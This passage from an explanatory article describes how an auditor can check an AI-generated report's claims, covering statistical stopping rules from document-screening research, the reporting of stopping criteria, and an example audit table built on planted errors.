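The hospital's auditor could do the same. Suppose she checks the 80 most suspicious claims and finds 12 errors. She wants to be 95% sure that she has found at least 80% of all the errors in the report. Twelve is 80% of 15, so she has to rule out more than three errors among the other 120 claims. If four remained, a random sample of 63 would have a 4.8% chance of missing them all, so she has to check 63 more claims and find no errors, for a total of 143 of the 200. To be 95% sure of having found 95% of the errors, she would need to check 114 of the remaining 120 and find none.

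A guarantee like this therefore saves little work on a report of this length, and it holds only if she recognises every error she reads. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule saved only 17% of the reading on average, even on real sets of research papers, which are much larger.

Other rules save more work but are less safe. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) tested 15 stopping rules on 81 real sets of documents. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's reliably reached its target, and it often continued for longer than necessary. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison. The ranking software often found nothing new for a while and then turned up more relevant documents. Most of the rules stopped too early, during these gaps.

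Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, say that a lack of valid statistical guarantees had discouraged the use of these methods in some legal contexts. They developed stopping rules based on random samples that provide such guarantees. They also found that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of review work, because it keeps people from reading far past their target.

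Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, instead stop when the documents read so far contain enough information to make a decision. On a standard set of reviews of medical tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusion was consistent with all the available evidence. The hospital could use a rule like this if it only has to decide whether to accept the AI report. It could agree in advance, for example, to send the report back if the auditor finds more than ten errors, and she could stop at the eleventh. But this rule would not suit a committee that plans to correct the report and use it.

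### What an audit report should state

Reviewers often don't say how they decided to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews that had used software to exclude some papers without anyone reading them. Fifty-seven did not state their stopping criteria, so readers could not judge how many relevant papers the reviewers might have missed.

An audit of an AI report should begin by defining its units, because "two errors" could mean two wrong numbers or two wrong paragraphs. Smaller units also make reviewers more consistent. When Krishna and colleagues had annotators judge summaries clause by clause instead of as a whole, the typical spread between their scores on one set of summaries fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100.

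The audit should also specify the reading order, because reviewers may catch fewer errors towards the end. A random order keeps any such decline from falling on the same sections every time. If the auditor has to stop early, the claims she has checked are also still a random sample.

The table shows what the hospital's auditor might write if she checked all 20 high-stakes claims and a random 60 of the others.

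| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Units | 200 claims, each of which can be right or wrong on its own |
| Sampling | All 20 high-stakes claims, and 60 of the other 180, with six from each section |
| Order of reading | High-stakes claims first, then the sample in random order |
| Stopping point | Fixed at 80 claims before reading; she checked all 80 and left 120 unread |
| Hit rate | Six of ten planted errors (95% interval 26% to 88%) |
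| Errors found, by severity | One serious error among the high-stakes claims, now corrected; none in the sample |
| Estimate | No more than about 13 errors among the other 180 claims, with 95% confidence, if the hit rate is 60% |

The interval for the hit rate belongs in the report because the estimate depends heavily on that rate. If the auditor really catches only 26% of errors, the upper limit rises from 13 errors to about 32.
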